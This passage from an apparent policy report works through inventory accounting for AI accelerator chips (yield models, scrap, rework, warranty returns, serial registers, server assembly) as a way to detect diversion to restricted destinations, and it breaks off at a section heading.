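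A quarter has 13 weeks. If production is steady and the lag is ten weeks, 10/13 of the logic dies in the accelerators sold this quarter came from wafers finished last quarter. With a lag of 12 weeks, the share is 12/13. In the example, the difference amounts to the dies for about 67,000 packages. For packaging, Epoch AI uses a share of two-thirds, although eight weeks out of 13 is about 62%. Two-thirds is reasonable for estimating each designer's share of the market, but in the example it would put about 22,000 packages in the wrong quarter.

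A cut-off error has the same effect. The plant in the example starts 434,000 packages in 13 weeks, or about 33,000 a week. If the memory maker closes its books on a Friday and the packaging plant does so a week later, about 33,000 packages move from one period to another. This is almost twice as many as the plant lost to faults in the whole quarter, and more than the 10,000 missing accelerators at the lower end of Baker's range for a serious violation.

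Companies' existing books could easily close more than a week apart. Epoch AI notes that Nvidia's last financial year ended on 26 January 2026, nearly four weeks after the calendar year. At the example's rate, the plant would start more than 120,000 packages in that time. Under BIS's *Reporting requirements for “front-end fabricators”*, foundries must report their sales of certain advanced chips for quarters that end on the last day of January, April, July and October, a month after the calendar quarters. Inspectors would therefore have to ask for separate figures with a common cut-off date instead of using those that companies already publish or file.

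Even with a common date, lags can cause errors. Suppose packaging normally takes eight weeks, so about 267,000 packages are on the line at any time. During the quarter the line slows, and by the end packaging takes nine weeks. The plant still starts 434,000 packages, but only 400,600 leave the line, including failures. An inspector who assumed a constant eight weeks would wrongly conclude that 33,400 packages had disappeared.

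Counting the unfinished packages on the cut-off date shows where they are. The balance is

267,000 opening + 434,000 started − 400,600 passed or failed − 300,400 closing = 0

Counting unfinished work is worth the effort because the inspector then doesn't need to know how long packaging takes. Every package has passed, failed or stayed on the line.

The plant and its suppliers also have to agree on when a part counts as used. Epoch AI's methodology counts an HBM stack as used when its package enters the packaging line, but an example in its FAQ treats unfinished Blackwell chips as having used no memory yet. The example has 267,000 packages on the line, so the choice changes the count of used stacks by more than two million. Either convention works if the plant reports unfinished packages separately from unused stacks and nobody counts a stack twice.

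Some timing error remains even then. Goods in transit are in neither company's stock, so both the sender and the recipient need to list them. If a count takes two days, the plant must stop moving packages or record every move so that it doesn't count the same trolley of packages in two rooms. A dishonest plant could also claim 10,000 more unfinished packages than it has, but it would have to repeat the claim every quarter, and an inspector who counted the packages on the line would find too few.

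### Totals, lot records or serial numbers

Quarterly totals are the easiest records to collect. A few dozen numbers could cover one product's whole supply chain, from foundry to server assembler. Governments already ask for some of them. In its quarterly report to BIS, a foundry must name the designer and product and state how many chips it sold, although it may leave out sales to designers that BIS has both approved and authorised. Under a January 2026 rule in the Federal Register, companies applying for a licence to sell chips such as the H200 to China must state how many they have shipped in the United States.

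Totals can show that many parts are missing at a particular stage, but not which parts, and they are poor at revealing small losses. The 20,000 wafers in the example make up 800 lots, each with about 1,085 good dies, enough for some 520 accelerators after packaging losses. If one lot vanished between the foundry and the packaging plant, and the foundry's count of good dies was only an estimate, the totals wouldn't reveal the loss, because a fall in yield from 70% to 69.9% would remove more dies than that.

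With lot records, the packaging plant would list 799 lots received out of 800 shipped, and the inspector would know which one to ask about. Lot records are also dated, so the inspector could work out the balance for any cut-off date. They would also show if one lot had a yield of 40% when those before and after it had 70%. The factories already have most of the data. The main difficulties are tracking lots that split and merge, and letting inspectors see yields that companies regard as secret. Lot records wouldn't help much against someone who took five good dies from every lot, which would add up to 4,000 dies in the quarter with no lot missing.

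A serial register has an entry for each accelerator, with its current holder and location, and may also list the dies and HBM stacks inside it. Seven of the eight treaty proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include a register of where chips are. In the version Scher and Thiergart describe, data centre operators would register their chips with a central regulator and update the entries when they sold any. Scher and Thiergart believe this could be ready in less than a year. A register can identify accelerators that never arrived and show when the same serial number appears in two data centres. If it includes the HBM stacks, it can also reveal that a plant has swapped a good stack for a dead one.

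Much of the technical groundwork for tracing chips exists. Foundries have long used chip IDs to trace defects, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *The Need for Traceability in Auto Chips*. SEMI, the chip industry's standards body, published the *Specification for Single Device Traceability for the Supply Chain* (2019) for identifying individual devices throughout the supply chain, including packages with several dies. Another SEMI standard, E142, provides a common way to record which parts went into which product, from the wafer to the finished system. Huntley reports in *Traceability and Security across the Supply Chain* that SEMI also began a standard for recording who has had custody of a device, but decided to build agreement in the industry before going further.

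Getting companies to use such systems together is the difficult part. Amkor says that factories must replace manual record-keeping with automatic data capture, and that agreeing on data formats across the supply chain is the biggest challenge. Its experience comes from car chips, where everyone wants to find the cause of a failure and so has reason to keep accurate records. A company diverting accelerators would have reason to keep inaccurate ones. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* suggests putting serial numbers on a blockchain, a shared record that is hard to alter. This would stop a company from quietly deleting a chip's entry, but the company could still fail to record the chip at all.

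A register of finished accelerators can't replace the totals, because only the counts of dies and stacks would show that a plant had used more parts than its registered output required. But the totals wouldn't show which data centre had received a stolen accelerator.

The accounts could sensibly start with totals from every stage and serial numbers from final test onwards. Factories would keep their lot records on site for inspectors to consult when the totals don't match. Registering each die and HBM stack as well would mean eleven entries for every Blackwell processor instead of one. The extra entries are easiest to justify for HBM, because a swapped stack leaves the totals unchanged.

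## Estimating honest losses from yield, binning and salvage

The example quarter assumed that 70% of the foundry's dies were usable. An error of one percentage point would change the count by 12,400 dies, or about 6,000 accelerators, so the accuracy of the accounts depends on how well outsiders can estimate yield.

### Why large dies fail

A stray particle or a broken wire can ruin a die. Engineers measure the frequency of such faults as defect density, the average number of fatal defects per square centimetre of wafer. If defects land at random, a large die is more likely to contain one than a small die.

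*Statistical Yield Modeling for IC Manufacture* derives the simplest formula, known as the Poisson model, by imagining a chip with a huge number of components, each with a tiny chance of failing. The probability that none of them fails is

yield = exp(−A × D)

where A is the area of the die in square centimetres and D is the defect density. A die of 800 mm² has an area of 8 cm². At 0.1 defects per cm² it has 0.8 defects on average, and exp(−0.8) is 0.45, so about 45% of dies have no defects. That would be 28 of the 62 dies on a wafer. A phone chip of 100 mm², made on the same process, would have a yield of 90%.

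A yield percentage therefore means little without a die size. Pat Gelsinger, the former head of Intel, made this complaint in December 2024 about reports of a yield above 60% in trial production on TSMC's 2 nm process, according to TrendForce's *TSMC’s 2nm Trial Yield Reportedly Exceeds 60%*. Under the Poisson model, a 60% yield implies 0.51 defects per cm² on a 100 mm² chip but 0.064, an eighth as many, on an 800 mm² chip.

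### When defects cluster

The Poisson formula badly underestimates yield for large chips, as *Statistical Yield Modeling for IC Manufacture* points out, because real defects cluster. Some wafers, and some parts of a wafer, have many more defects than others, and several defects on one die ruin only that die. Suppose half the wafers have 0.05 defects per cm² and half have 0.15. Then 67% of the 800 mm² dies on the cleaner wafers have no defects, compared with 30% on the others, so the overall yield is 49% instead of the 45% the formula gives for the average of 0.1.

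Later models let the density vary. Murphy's assumes that densities follow a triangular distribution, with values near the average the most common, which leads to

yield = ((1 − exp(−AD)) / AD)²

For the 800 mm² die this gives 47%. The negative binomial model adds a clustering parameter, c, that engineers can fit to a factory's own results:

yield = (1 + AD/c)⁻ᶜ

A low value of c means strong clustering. With c = 2 the yield is 51%, and with c = 10 it is 46%. As c grows, the yield approaches the Poisson figure, as *Multilevel Clustering Fault Model for IC Manufacture* also notes. *Chiplet Actuary* uses the negative binomial form, which it describes as one of the two most widely used.

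At the same average defect density, the expected yield could be 45% or 51% depending on the formula. Over 20,000 wafers, the difference is about 75,000 dies, or about 37,000 Blackwell-sized packages. *Uncertainty-Aware End-to-End Co-Design of Neural Network Processors* (2026) therefore gives both the defect density and the clustering parameter as ranges for each process. An inspector can use the formulas to judge whether a declared yield is plausible, but the accounts themselves need measured yields.

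### Switching off the faulty part

Accelerators contain many copies of the same compute unit, so a designer can plan to salvage dies with some faulty copies by switching those copies off and selling the dies. Suppose 60% of the 800 mm² die consists of units that the manufacturer can switch off individually, and the other 40% is circuitry that every die needs.

With 0.8 defects per die on average, 36% of dies have exactly one defect. In 60% of those, the defect is in an area the manufacturer can switch off, so tolerating one defect raises the usable share from 45% to about 67%. Another 14% of dies have two defects. In 36% of those, both defects are in areas that can be switched off, so tolerating two defects raises the usable share to about 72%. Tolerating more defects can raise it only to about 73%, the share of dies with no defects in the essential 40% of their area.

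Nvidia's H100 doesn't use its whole die. The die measures 814 mm² and has 144 compute units, called streaming multiprocessors (NVIDIA, 2022). The H100 for Nvidia's SXM5 server boards has 132 of them enabled, or 92%. The H100 on a standard PCIe card has 114, or 79%. Both also use only 50 of the 60 megabytes of on-chip cache.

NVIDIA doesn't give the reason. Spheron, a cloud provider and not an authoritative source, says that dies unable to run 132 units reliably can go into PCIe cards. NVIDIA's own description supports this, since the die has eight clusters of 18 units and the PCIe version may have seven or eight of them working. A die that has lost a whole cluster has at most 126 units left, too few for the SXM5 version but enough for the PCIe card.

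Scattered defects can't explain many of the PCIe dies, though. The units come in pairs, and the SXM5 version has six pairs to spare, so a die would need faults in at least seven pairs to fall below 132 units. At 0.1 defects per cm², and with units that can be switched off covering 60% of the die, fewer than one die in a million would have seven or more defects in that area. Most PCIe dies must therefore have another cause. One badly placed defect might have disabled a whole cluster of units, or an unusual number of defects might have fallen close together. Some units might work but run too slowly or use too much power. Or Nvidia might have switched off working units to fill orders for the cheaper card. A defect model can't predict how many dies end up in each version, so the company has to report those numbers.

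### One wafer, several products

Binning means sorting dies by quality, and each grade is a bin. The table follows 1,000 hypothetical wafers of a design that uses one die per accelerator and sells in two versions.

| Bin | From wafer test | Regraded later | Packaged | Still in store |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 37,200 | −2,000 | 34,000 | 1,200 |
| Low | 6,200 | +2,000 | 8,000 | 200 |
| Failed | 18,600 | 0 | 0 | 18,600 |
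| Total | 62,000 | 0 | 42,000 | 20,000 |

The plant had more orders for the low version than it had low dies, so it used 2,000 high ones. An inspector who compared only high dies with high accelerators would find 2,000 missing. Checking only the total would show no discrepancy, but it would also show none if the plant had moved 2,000 good dies into the failed bin to sell when it got the chance. Each regrading therefore needs its own entry, with the wafer number and the die's position.

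Among failed dies, the accounts should also list those that partly work separately from dead ones, ideally with the number of working units on each. An H100 die with 100 working units is a reject for both versions, yet it has 88% as many units as a PCIe card. If Nvidia introduced a third version with 96 units, thousands of old rejects could immediately become usable stock.

### What yields are typical

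Epoch AI considers yields of 50% to 85% typical, with lower yields for larger dies. It counts every die that passes testing, which would include salvaged ones. The 72% yield for the 800 mm² die in the example is therefore within the range, although only 45% of the dies are perfect. Epoch AI takes its parameters from public specifications, analysts and the press because neither TSMC nor the chip designers disclose them.

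That range is far too wide for accounting. In the example quarter, a 50% yield would give 620,000 usable dies and an 85% yield would give 1,054,000. The difference would be enough for 217,000 packages, half the number the plant started.

TSMC has occasionally published defect densities. Cutress (2020), in *‘Better Yield on 5nm than 7nm’*, reported that TSMC's 5 nm process had 0.10 to 0.11 defects per cm² in August 2020, and that its 7 nm process had reached 0.09 three quarters after volume production began. Going from 0.10 to 0.11 lowers the usable share of the 800 mm² dies, with up to two defects tolerated, from 72% to 69%. Over 20,000 wafers, that difference is enough dies for about 15,000 accelerators. Blackwell uses a later member of the 5 nm family, whose current defect density is probably lower.

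Packaging losses are smaller and easier to estimate. Epoch AI estimates yields of 95% to 99% for CoWoS-S, the mature version of TSMC's packaging process. Blackwell uses CoWoS-L, a more complicated version that began with lower yields. In 2025 Epoch AI still assumed a somewhat lower yield for it than for CoWoS-S. In May 2026 TSMC said that yields exceeded 98% for CoWoS packages 5.5 times the area a lithography machine can expose at once, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC touts advanced packaging, 2nm progress at tech symposium* (2026). By August it claimed more than 98% across several AI customers' products and up to 99% for some, according to TrendForce's *TSMC’s 5.5-Reticle CoWoS Reportedly Tops 99% Yield* (2026).

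These are a seller's claims at promotional events, and an inspector would need to know whether they include packages that fail final test. If they are right, the 4% loss in the example quarter was too high. At a 98% yield the plant would have lost 8,680 packages instead of 17,360, and at 99% only 4,340. A plant that still claimed a 4% loss would need to justify it.

The same allowance won't suit every packaging process. DIGITIMES (2026) carried a report in September that Google was considering CoWoS as a backup for a 2027 accelerator because substrate yields were lagging for EMIB-T, Intel's competing technology. Ho (2026), in *Behind CoWoS (part 1)*, describes an early CoWoS crisis over thin interposers in which the yield was 0%.

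### The first quarters of a product

Defect density falls as a factory finds and fixes the causes of defects. At a symposium in April 2025, TSMC presented defect densities for four generations of its processes, from three quarters before mass production to six quarters after. Defect density fell substantially in all four, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC discloses N2 defect density*, but the 5 nm process improved fastest at the beginning and the 7 nm process more gradually. TSMC attributed faster improvement mainly to larger volumes and a greater variety of products. Its 2 nm process is now in mass production, and TSMC says yields are higher than they were for the 3 nm process at the same point, TVBS News reports.

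The table shows how such a decline could affect the 800 mm² die. The densities are invented, and a usable die may have up to two defects in its switchable area.

| Quarter | Defects per cm² | Defect-free dies | Usable dies | Usable dies per wafer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 20% | 49% | 30 |
| 2 | 0.15 | 30% | 60% | 37 |
| 3 | 0.12 | 38% | 67% | 41 |
| 4 | 0.10 | 45% | 72% | 44 |

If an inspector used the first quarter's yield to predict the second quarter's output, a foundry that finished 20,000 wafers could remove about 133,000 usable dies and still match the prediction. Inspectors need to update the expected yield as the product's yield changes, at least quarterly and preferably for each lot.

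Yields don't always improve smoothly. CoWoS-L yields recovered by late 2024 after a change to a mask, the template for printing a layer of circuits. A sudden rise or fall in yield should have an engineering change behind it, and an inspector can ask to see the record of that change.

### A usable die recorded as failed

In the example quarter, a foundry could get 20,000 extra dies by recording just one good die per wafer as failed, which would lower its declared yield from 70% to 68.4%. If it also obtained 80,000 HBM stacks, it could have the dies made into 9,600 accelerators, close to the lower end of Baker's range for a serious violation.

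Luck can't explain a difference that large. If the true chance of a usable die were exactly 70% and dies failed independently, the number of usable dies out of 1.24 million would typically vary by only about 500. But nobody outside the foundry knows the true chance to within 1.6 percentage points, and published figures don't narrow it down that far. A later section calculates how this uncertainty affects the alarm threshold. The inspector can reduce the uncertainty by checking the declared yield in several ways.

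**Test logs.** A wafer tester records measurements for each die as well as a pass or fail. If a foundry marked a good die as a reject by changing only the final result, the log would still show a full set of good measurements. The foundry could fake the measurements too, but they would have to resemble those from real failures. If the tester stops at the first fault, bad dies also take less time to test than good ones, so a batch with many false rejects would have taken longer to test than its reject count suggests.

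Detailed records of individual dies almost certainly exist. Jun He, TSMC's vice president in charge of advanced packaging, said in August 2026 that the company uses algorithms to pair dies with suitable characteristics, according to *台積電5.5倍光罩CoWoS量產 良率最高99%、2029年挑戰14倍* from the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網. Pairing dies this way requires more than a count of good dies per wafer. Seeing the records would still require permission, and a later section covers how companies might share them without revealing trade secrets.

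A wafer map shows which die positions passed testing and which failed. Over 20,000 wafers, the failure rate at any one position should be very stable. If someone stole 20,000 good dies by recording them as failures, and took them all from the same ten positions, the failure rate at each of those positions would rise by ten percentage points. A careful thief would spread the false rejects evenly across the wafer. That would raise the rate at every position by 1.6 points, which would look like a slightly higher defect density.

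The inspector can estimate a chip's yield from the yield of another product made on the same process, which gives the defect density. A small chip is a poor guide to a large one because a small error in its yield becomes a larger one in the prediction. If a 100 mm² phone chip has a yield of 90%, the Poisson model predicts that 43% of 800 mm² dies will be defect-free. If the phone chip's yield is 91%, the prediction is 47%.

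Other large dies are a better guide, and more will soon be available for comparison. Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD are all moving accelerators to TSMC's 3 nm process in 2026, according to The Decoder's *AI chips are pushing everything else off TSMC's most advanced production lines*. Past generations can also help. Nvidia's main data-centre dies stayed between 814 and 826 mm² for three generations, according to *NVIDIA Hopper GPU Architecture and H100 Accelerator Announced*, so die size explains almost none of the difference in their yields. However, designs differ in how much of the die they can switch off, and comparing products would not expose a foundry that understated every product's yield by the same amount.

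However, the designer might notice false rejects. If it pays for each wafer rather than each good die, every false reject is a chip it paid for and could have sold. This makes the designer a useful check, as long as it isn't involved in the diversion.

**Retesting rejects.** The inspector can retest a random sample of the dies reported as failed. In the example, the failed bin would contain 372,000 real failures and 20,000 good dies, or about 5% good dies. By Baker's formula for random checks, a sample of 58 would give a 95% chance of including at least one good die. If the foundry had hidden only 2,000 good dies, the inspector would need to test about 560, still a very small share of the rejects.

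Finding one good die among the rejects wouldn't prove much, because an honest test sometimes fails a good die, for instance when a probe makes poor contact. Suppose 1% of honest rejects pass a retest. In a sample of 300, the inspector would expect about three passes from an honest foundry and about 18 from the one hiding 20,000 dies. To make the comparison fair, inspectors could first measure the honest rate on lots they had watched through the original test.

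The foundry could also rig the retest so that every die fails. The inspector can guard against this by mixing in dies that have already passed and checking whether they pass again. The retest should also count the working units on each die, since a die with too few to be sold as the cheapest version may still be worth stealing.

Retesting works only if the good dies are still in the failed bin. A foundry that had already taken them would need to show the inspector other dies in their place or claim to have destroyed them.

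Ilhan, Withers and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* that no single technique gives enough protection against attacks on chip production. They focus on whether hardware is genuine rather than how much of it there is, but no single check is enough for yield either. A thief who spreads false rejects evenly across the wafer to avoid a suspicious pattern on the wafer map must still invent measurements for each one and keep 20,000 good dies out of a random sample.

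## Accounting for scrap, rework and returned chips

If a foundry records good dies as failed, an inspector could detect this by sampling its rejects, but only if the foundry has to keep them. In the simplest kind of balance, a recorded loss is subtracted from the stock and nobody has to account for that unit again, even if it is in a storeroom and still works.

Shipments are easier to check than scrap because the recipient also records them. If a packaging plant falsely claims to have scrapped 10,000 accelerators, no customer will report them missing, because none was expecting them.

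### What nuclear inspectors do with waste

Nuclear operators have two main ways to take waste out of their inventory. They can measure it and throw it away, which is called a measured discard. If the material can't be recovered for the time being, they can store it as retained waste. Retained waste no longer counts as inventory but stays under safeguards, and the IAEA's accounting handbook calls for separate records of it. The amount in storage should equal everything put in minus everything taken out. If a batch returns to production, the operator has to use the same figures as when it wrote the batch off, so a batch recorded as 5 kg going in can't be recorded as 3 kg coming out.

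The handbook lists transfers to waste among the steps that may need a national authority's approval. It also tells the authority to examine records of measured discards and look for trends.

Finch and Smith (2019) point out in *Reducing Safeguards Accounting and Verification Efforts on Retained Wastes* that safeguards continue after waste is stored or buried. Safeguards can end only after the IAEA determines that nobody can use or recover the material. The IAEA has no reporting code for bringing such material back, so an operator who recovers some must report an accidental gain and explain it.

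Chip accounts could treat all scrap like retained waste, except that inspectors should include it in the physical count. Failed units would move from working stock to a scrap account with its own balance:

closing scrap = opening scrap + units written off − units returned to production − units destroyed before a witness

Suppose the packaging plant starts the example quarter with 5,000 failed packages in a locked store and adds the 17,360 that fail during the quarter. It returns 360 that pass a second test and destroys 16,000 while an inspector watches. The store should then contain 6,000. If the inspector counts 5,700, someone has to find the other 300. The expected gap is zero because the calculation uses a count of packages that have already failed, not a forecast of how many will fail.

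Storage isn't a serious obstacle, because the 372,000 dies that failed in the example quarter would weigh a little over half a tonne at full wafer thickness. Engineers need some failed parts to find out what went wrong, and they may have to cut them open. The plant can record these parts as loans from the scrap account and keep the pieces.

The table lists entries that could open and close the record for each kind of unit.

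| Unit | Opening entry | Closing entry |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected wafer | Wafer number, process step, reason | Witnessed destruction |
| Failed die | Wafer number, position, number of working units | Witnessed destruction, or regrading as usable |
| Failed package | Serial or lot number, test result, dies and stacks inside | Witnessed destruction, or a later pass at final test |
| Board sent for rework | Serial numbers of board and accelerator, workshop, date | Return of the same accelerator, or transfer to scrap |
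| Warranty claim | Serial numbers of the faulty unit and its replacement | Arrival of the faulty unit, then repair or witnessed destruction |
| Retired accelerator | Serial number, last user, buyer | Witnessed destruction |

### Wafers and dies

A wafer scrapped halfway through production has no working chips on it, but a foundry could record a wafer as scrapped and then finish it. The process step in the opening entry helps detect this, because a wafer that left the line at step 300 shouldn't appear in the log of the machine that does step 400. An inspector can search the logs for the ID numbers of scrapped wafers without learning anything about what the machines do.

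The inspector can check failed dies by comparing the scrap with the wafer map. The plant saws the wafer while it is stuck to a film, picks off the good dies, and usually leaves the rest behind. If the map shows 18 failures and the film still holds 18 dies in the same positions, nobody has taken any of them. The inspector can retest a sample to check that they really failed. The dies should be destroyed only after that retest, since crushed dies can't be tested.

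### Failed packages

At a 4% loss, the plant in the example wrote off 17,360 packages in the quarter. If a tenth of them were actually good, it could divert 1,736 accelerators, enough for 217 servers. At that rate, it would take about a year and a half to reach 10,000, the lower end of Baker's range for a serious violation. A server with eight of Nvidia's B200 accelerators cost more than three million yuan in China in mid-2025, according to BNN Bloomberg's *In China, repair demand for banned Nvidia AI chipsets booms* (2025). At that price, the 217 servers diverted in one quarter would sell for over 650 million yuan, or about $90 million.

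An inspector can compare scrap rates across sites and products. The true loss in this case would be 3.6%, so the inspector would be looking for a difference of 0.4 percentage points. Two honest plants could easily differ by more than that, since one may have newer machines or a product that is harder to make. Two lines in the same building that package the same accelerator are easier to compare. The inspector can also compare the reasons given for failures. Theft might show up as a growing number of packages that failed for "other" reasons, mostly in the product with the highest black-market price. As with die yields, though, the inspector can't detect padded losses by comparing sites if every site pads them equally.

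The scrap store is a better place to look. If the 1,736 good packages are still there, they make up a tenth of the quarter's recorded failures, and testing 29 packages at random gives a 95% chance of finding at least one. If they have been removed, the store's count will be short by 1,736. The plant could replace them with dead packages, but it would need 1,736 with the right serial numbers.

Even a package that really failed may contain valuable parts, and the 17,360 in the example contain 138,880 HBM stacks. The chip research firm SemiAnalysis has assessed that a shortage of HBM, rather than of logic dies, limits how many accelerators China can make, according to Design & Reuse's *China's AI Chip Ambitions Limited by HBM Memory Supply, Notes Report*. So the inspector has to check that the memory is still on the failed packages, and whoever destroys them has to destroy the memory too, because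 drilling through only the logic dies would leave it intact.

### Memory removed from finished packages

It is uncertain how practical it is to remove HBM from a package and reuse it. The best-known evidence comes from SemiAnalysis. Its report *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, April 2025) claimed that HBM was still reaching China inside other products despite the American ban. The ban covers loose HBM stacks, but a finished chip containing HBM may still go to China if its computing performance is below a certain limit.

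According to the article, CoAsia Electronics, which distributes Samsung's HBM in Greater China, supplied an older generation of the memory to Faraday, a Taiwanese chip design company. Faraday had the packaging firm SPIL mount the memory beside a cheap logic die and shipped the packages to China, where buyers removed the memory to use in accelerators. The article describes the shipments themselves as technically allowed.

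The article quotes no response from CoAsia, Faraday, SPIL or Samsung, and it doesn't say how many stacks took this route or what share of them still worked afterwards. Its evidence is a steep rise in CoAsia's revenue after the controls took effect, which a rise in ordinary sales could also explain. It says only that its writers "think" the packages were made to come apart easily. SemiAnalysis repeated the main claim in August in *Scaling the Memory Wall* (Patel, Xie and Bennett, 2025), and its founder, Dylan Patel, repeated it in an interview, ChinaTalk's *Dylan Breaks Huawei and Tariffs Right*. All three accounts come from the same firm, so the later two don't independently confirm the first.

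Teardowns provide independent evidence that foreign memory got into Chinese accelerators. The chip-analysis company TechInsights took apart several of Huawei's Ascend 910C processors and found components from TSMC, Samsung and SK Hynix, including an older type of HBM, according to Bloomberg Government's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025). But the teardowns don't establish how the memory got there, and Huawei had stockpiled HBM before the December 2024 controls.

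If the claim is true, it is a problem for chip accounts because every balance would close. The memory maker shipped the stacks, the packaging plant mounted them all, and the customer received every package. A count like the one BIS requires for some HBM exports, which compares stacks sent with stacks in finished packages, would show nothing missing. Inspectors would have to ask why a cheap logic die needed expensive memory. The accounts should therefore cover every product that contains HBM, however slow its processor, and the register should list the stacks in each package until the package is destroyed.

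The claim is weaker evidence that memory can be recovered from ordinary scrap. If SemiAnalysis is right that someone designed those packages to be taken apart, removing memory from a normal accelerator is presumably harder. Inspectors should still assume it is possible, since witnessing the destruction of failed packages costs little compared with the value of the memory.

### Boards sent for rework

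Sometimes an accelerator works but the board under it doesn't. The server assembler then sends the board to a workshop, which repairs it or moves the accelerator to another board. During rework, the accelerator is not in stock, shipped or scrapped, and it can stay in rework for a long time if nobody asks about it. A monthly list of everything that has been in rework for more than, say, 60 days would give the inspector a place to start.

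The workshop could also keep a working accelerator and return a dead one on the repaired board. A record that lists only the board would not reveal the swap, so the opening entry needs the serial numbers of both the board and the accelerator.

Rework can also create gaps when nobody has stolen anything. Suppose the packaging plant reworks 1% of its 434,000 packages and records each of those as newly started. Its total rises by 4,340, and an inspector would look for 8,680 dies and 34,720 HBM stacks that never existed. The plant should count each package once, no matter how often it is reworked.

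### Warranty returns

Outside China, Nvidia usually replaces defective processors under warranty, which normally lasts three years, according to industry sources quoted by BNN Bloomberg. Each replacement is a new accelerator that leaves the factory without a new order. A customer who keeps the old one has two working accelerators after buying one if the old one works after all.

To prevent this, the accounts can match every replacement to a returned serial number, much as the IAEA matches shipments with receipts. The old unit stays in the customer's name until it arrives at the manufacturer or an authorised repairer. Replacements often go out before the old units come back, to keep the customer's data centre running, so some claims will always be open and the inspector needs to know how many are overdue. If half a million accelerators were under warranty and 2% needed replacing each year,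 there would be 10,000 replacements a year. If one in ten of the old units never came back, 1,000 accelerators would go missing each year.

Returned units may contain many good parts. In their August article, Patel and colleagues cite data from large cloud companies and say that HBM faults are the leading cause of processor failures. A Blackwell processor that comes back with one bad HBM stack may still have two good dies and seven good stacks. The manufacturer should therefore enter returned processors like this in the scrap account, along with the packages that failed in the factory.

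Warranty claims can also expose earlier diversions. Nvidia can't legally repair or replace restricted chips in China, so a Chinese owner who wanted a free replacement would have to send the faulty unit through another country. The unit might then arrive from someone who isn't its registered holder. A lack of claims can be a sign of diversion too. If similar customers replace 2% of their accelerators under warranty each year, a customer with 10,000 should make about 600 claims in three years. If it makes none, it may maintain its accelerators unusually well, or they may have been diverted.

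### Retired chips and the repair trade

An accelerator that a cloud company no longer wants may still be useful to someone who can't buy a new one, so the register should record a sale "for parts" as a change of holder and keep the accelerator listed. If a dismantler removes the memory stacks, they need their own entries. Used hardware is the hardest flow to follow because second-hand dealers, like the resellers Avellar and Grunewald describe, are numerous and small, and most have never kept such records.

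Such a market already exists for repairs. In July 2025 BNN Bloomberg reported that about a dozen small companies in China were repairing advanced Nvidia processors, according to two of them in Shenzhen. They mainly worked on the H100, which the United States had banned from sale to China before its launch. Repairing these chips is legal in China. One of the two companies handled up to 500 chips a month and had a test room for 256 servers, and the other handled up to 200 chips a month. Their services included diagnosing and repairing memory faults and replacing broken parts, but BNN Bloomberg didn't say where the parts came from.

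Nvidia responded that only it and its authorised partners can provide the service customers need, and that using restricted products without such support is "a nonstarter, both technically and economically". The economic claim is hard to believe, because the repairs are cheap for an owner who can't legally buy a replacement. One firm charged 10,000 to 20,000 yuan ($1,400 to $2,800) per repair, and the other charged about a tenth of the chip's original price.

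At full capacity, the two firms would repair 8,400 chips a year. Industry sources told BNN Bloomberg that a processor generally runs for two to five years before it needs repair, so a rough guess is that these two firms serve a stock of about 17,000 to 42,000 chips. The true number could be much lower, because the repair volumes are maximums reported by the firms themselves. Some of the chips are A100s, an older model that Chinese companies could buy legally until September 2022. But the guess also leaves out the other ten or so repair companies.

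This number is too rough for inspectors to use in a balance, but it is a reason not to assume that a diverted accelerator stops mattering after a few years. If the register dropped chips at the end of their expected life, the accounts would omit repaired chips that were still running.

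## Following accelerators through server assembly

From final test onwards, every accelerator has a serial number, so an inspector no longer has to estimate how many there should be. Accelerators are easy to count inside one assembler's building but harder to track after they leave, because they ship inside many different products, pass through resellers, and go to destinations that the assembler mostly cannot verify. The largest American smuggling cases concern finished servers rather than loose chips.

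### What an assembler receives and ships

One contract manufacturer may mount eight linked accelerators on a board, and another may build the board into a server with ordinary processors, memory, network cards and power supplies. Some customers order complete racks instead. Nvidia's GB300 NVL72 is a cabinet about two metres tall that holds 72 accelerators and 36 ordinary processors and can weigh more than 1,500 kg, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang*.

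An inspector therefore can't do much with a count of "systems shipped". Suppose an assembler starts a quarter with 3,000 accelerators in stock, receives 40,000, and ships the products in the table.

| Product | Units shipped | Accelerators in each | Accelerators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servers with eight accelerators | 2,400 | 8 | 19,200 |
| Servers with four accelerators | 300 | 4 | 1,200 |
| Complete racks | 200 | 72 | 14,400 |
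| Boards sold to other assemblers | 500 | 8 | 4,000 |
| Total | 3,400 | | 38,800 |

The assembler should have 4,200 accelerators left. An inspector who knew only that it had shipped 3,400 systems, and assumed each contained eight accelerators, would count 27,200 accelerators as shipped and wrongly conclude that 11,600 were missing.

The boards need their own line in the accounts because their buyers will build them into servers and report shipping those, so adding up every assembler's shipments would count the same 4,000 accelerators twice. The accounts should treat a board sale as a transfer between two assemblers, which the buyer confirms by serial number. Counting only servers would miss a board that someone removed from a server, because the number of servers would stay the same.

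Some alleged smugglers have also wanted chips rather than servers. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged* accuses three people of seeking millions of dollars' worth of chips from a California hardware company to ship to China through Thailand. In a separate case, the department's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* announces charges against four people over exports of Nvidia processors.

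Nvidia doesn't usually sell chips directly to the companies that use them, as Quartz's *Nvidia asked Supermicro and Dell how its advanced AI chips ended up* notes. Nvidia may therefore know only which server maker bought an accelerator, and the server maker may know only which distributor bought the server.

Thubron, in *Resellers are enabling China to access Nvidia AI chips*, describes a Reuters review of hundreds of Chinese tender documents. It found ten buyers that had obtained restricted Nvidia chips in Super Micro, Dell and Gigabyte servers after the United States tightened its rules in late 2023. The sellers were small firms, and Super Micro said they were not known customers. Dell said it had found no evidence of shipping products with the restricted chips. Nvidia said the products had been available before the restrictions and were a negligible fraction of its sales. Reuters couldn't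 tell whether the sellers were using up old stock, but anyone with the serial numbers and the makers' shipping dates could have found out quickly.

### The Super Micro case

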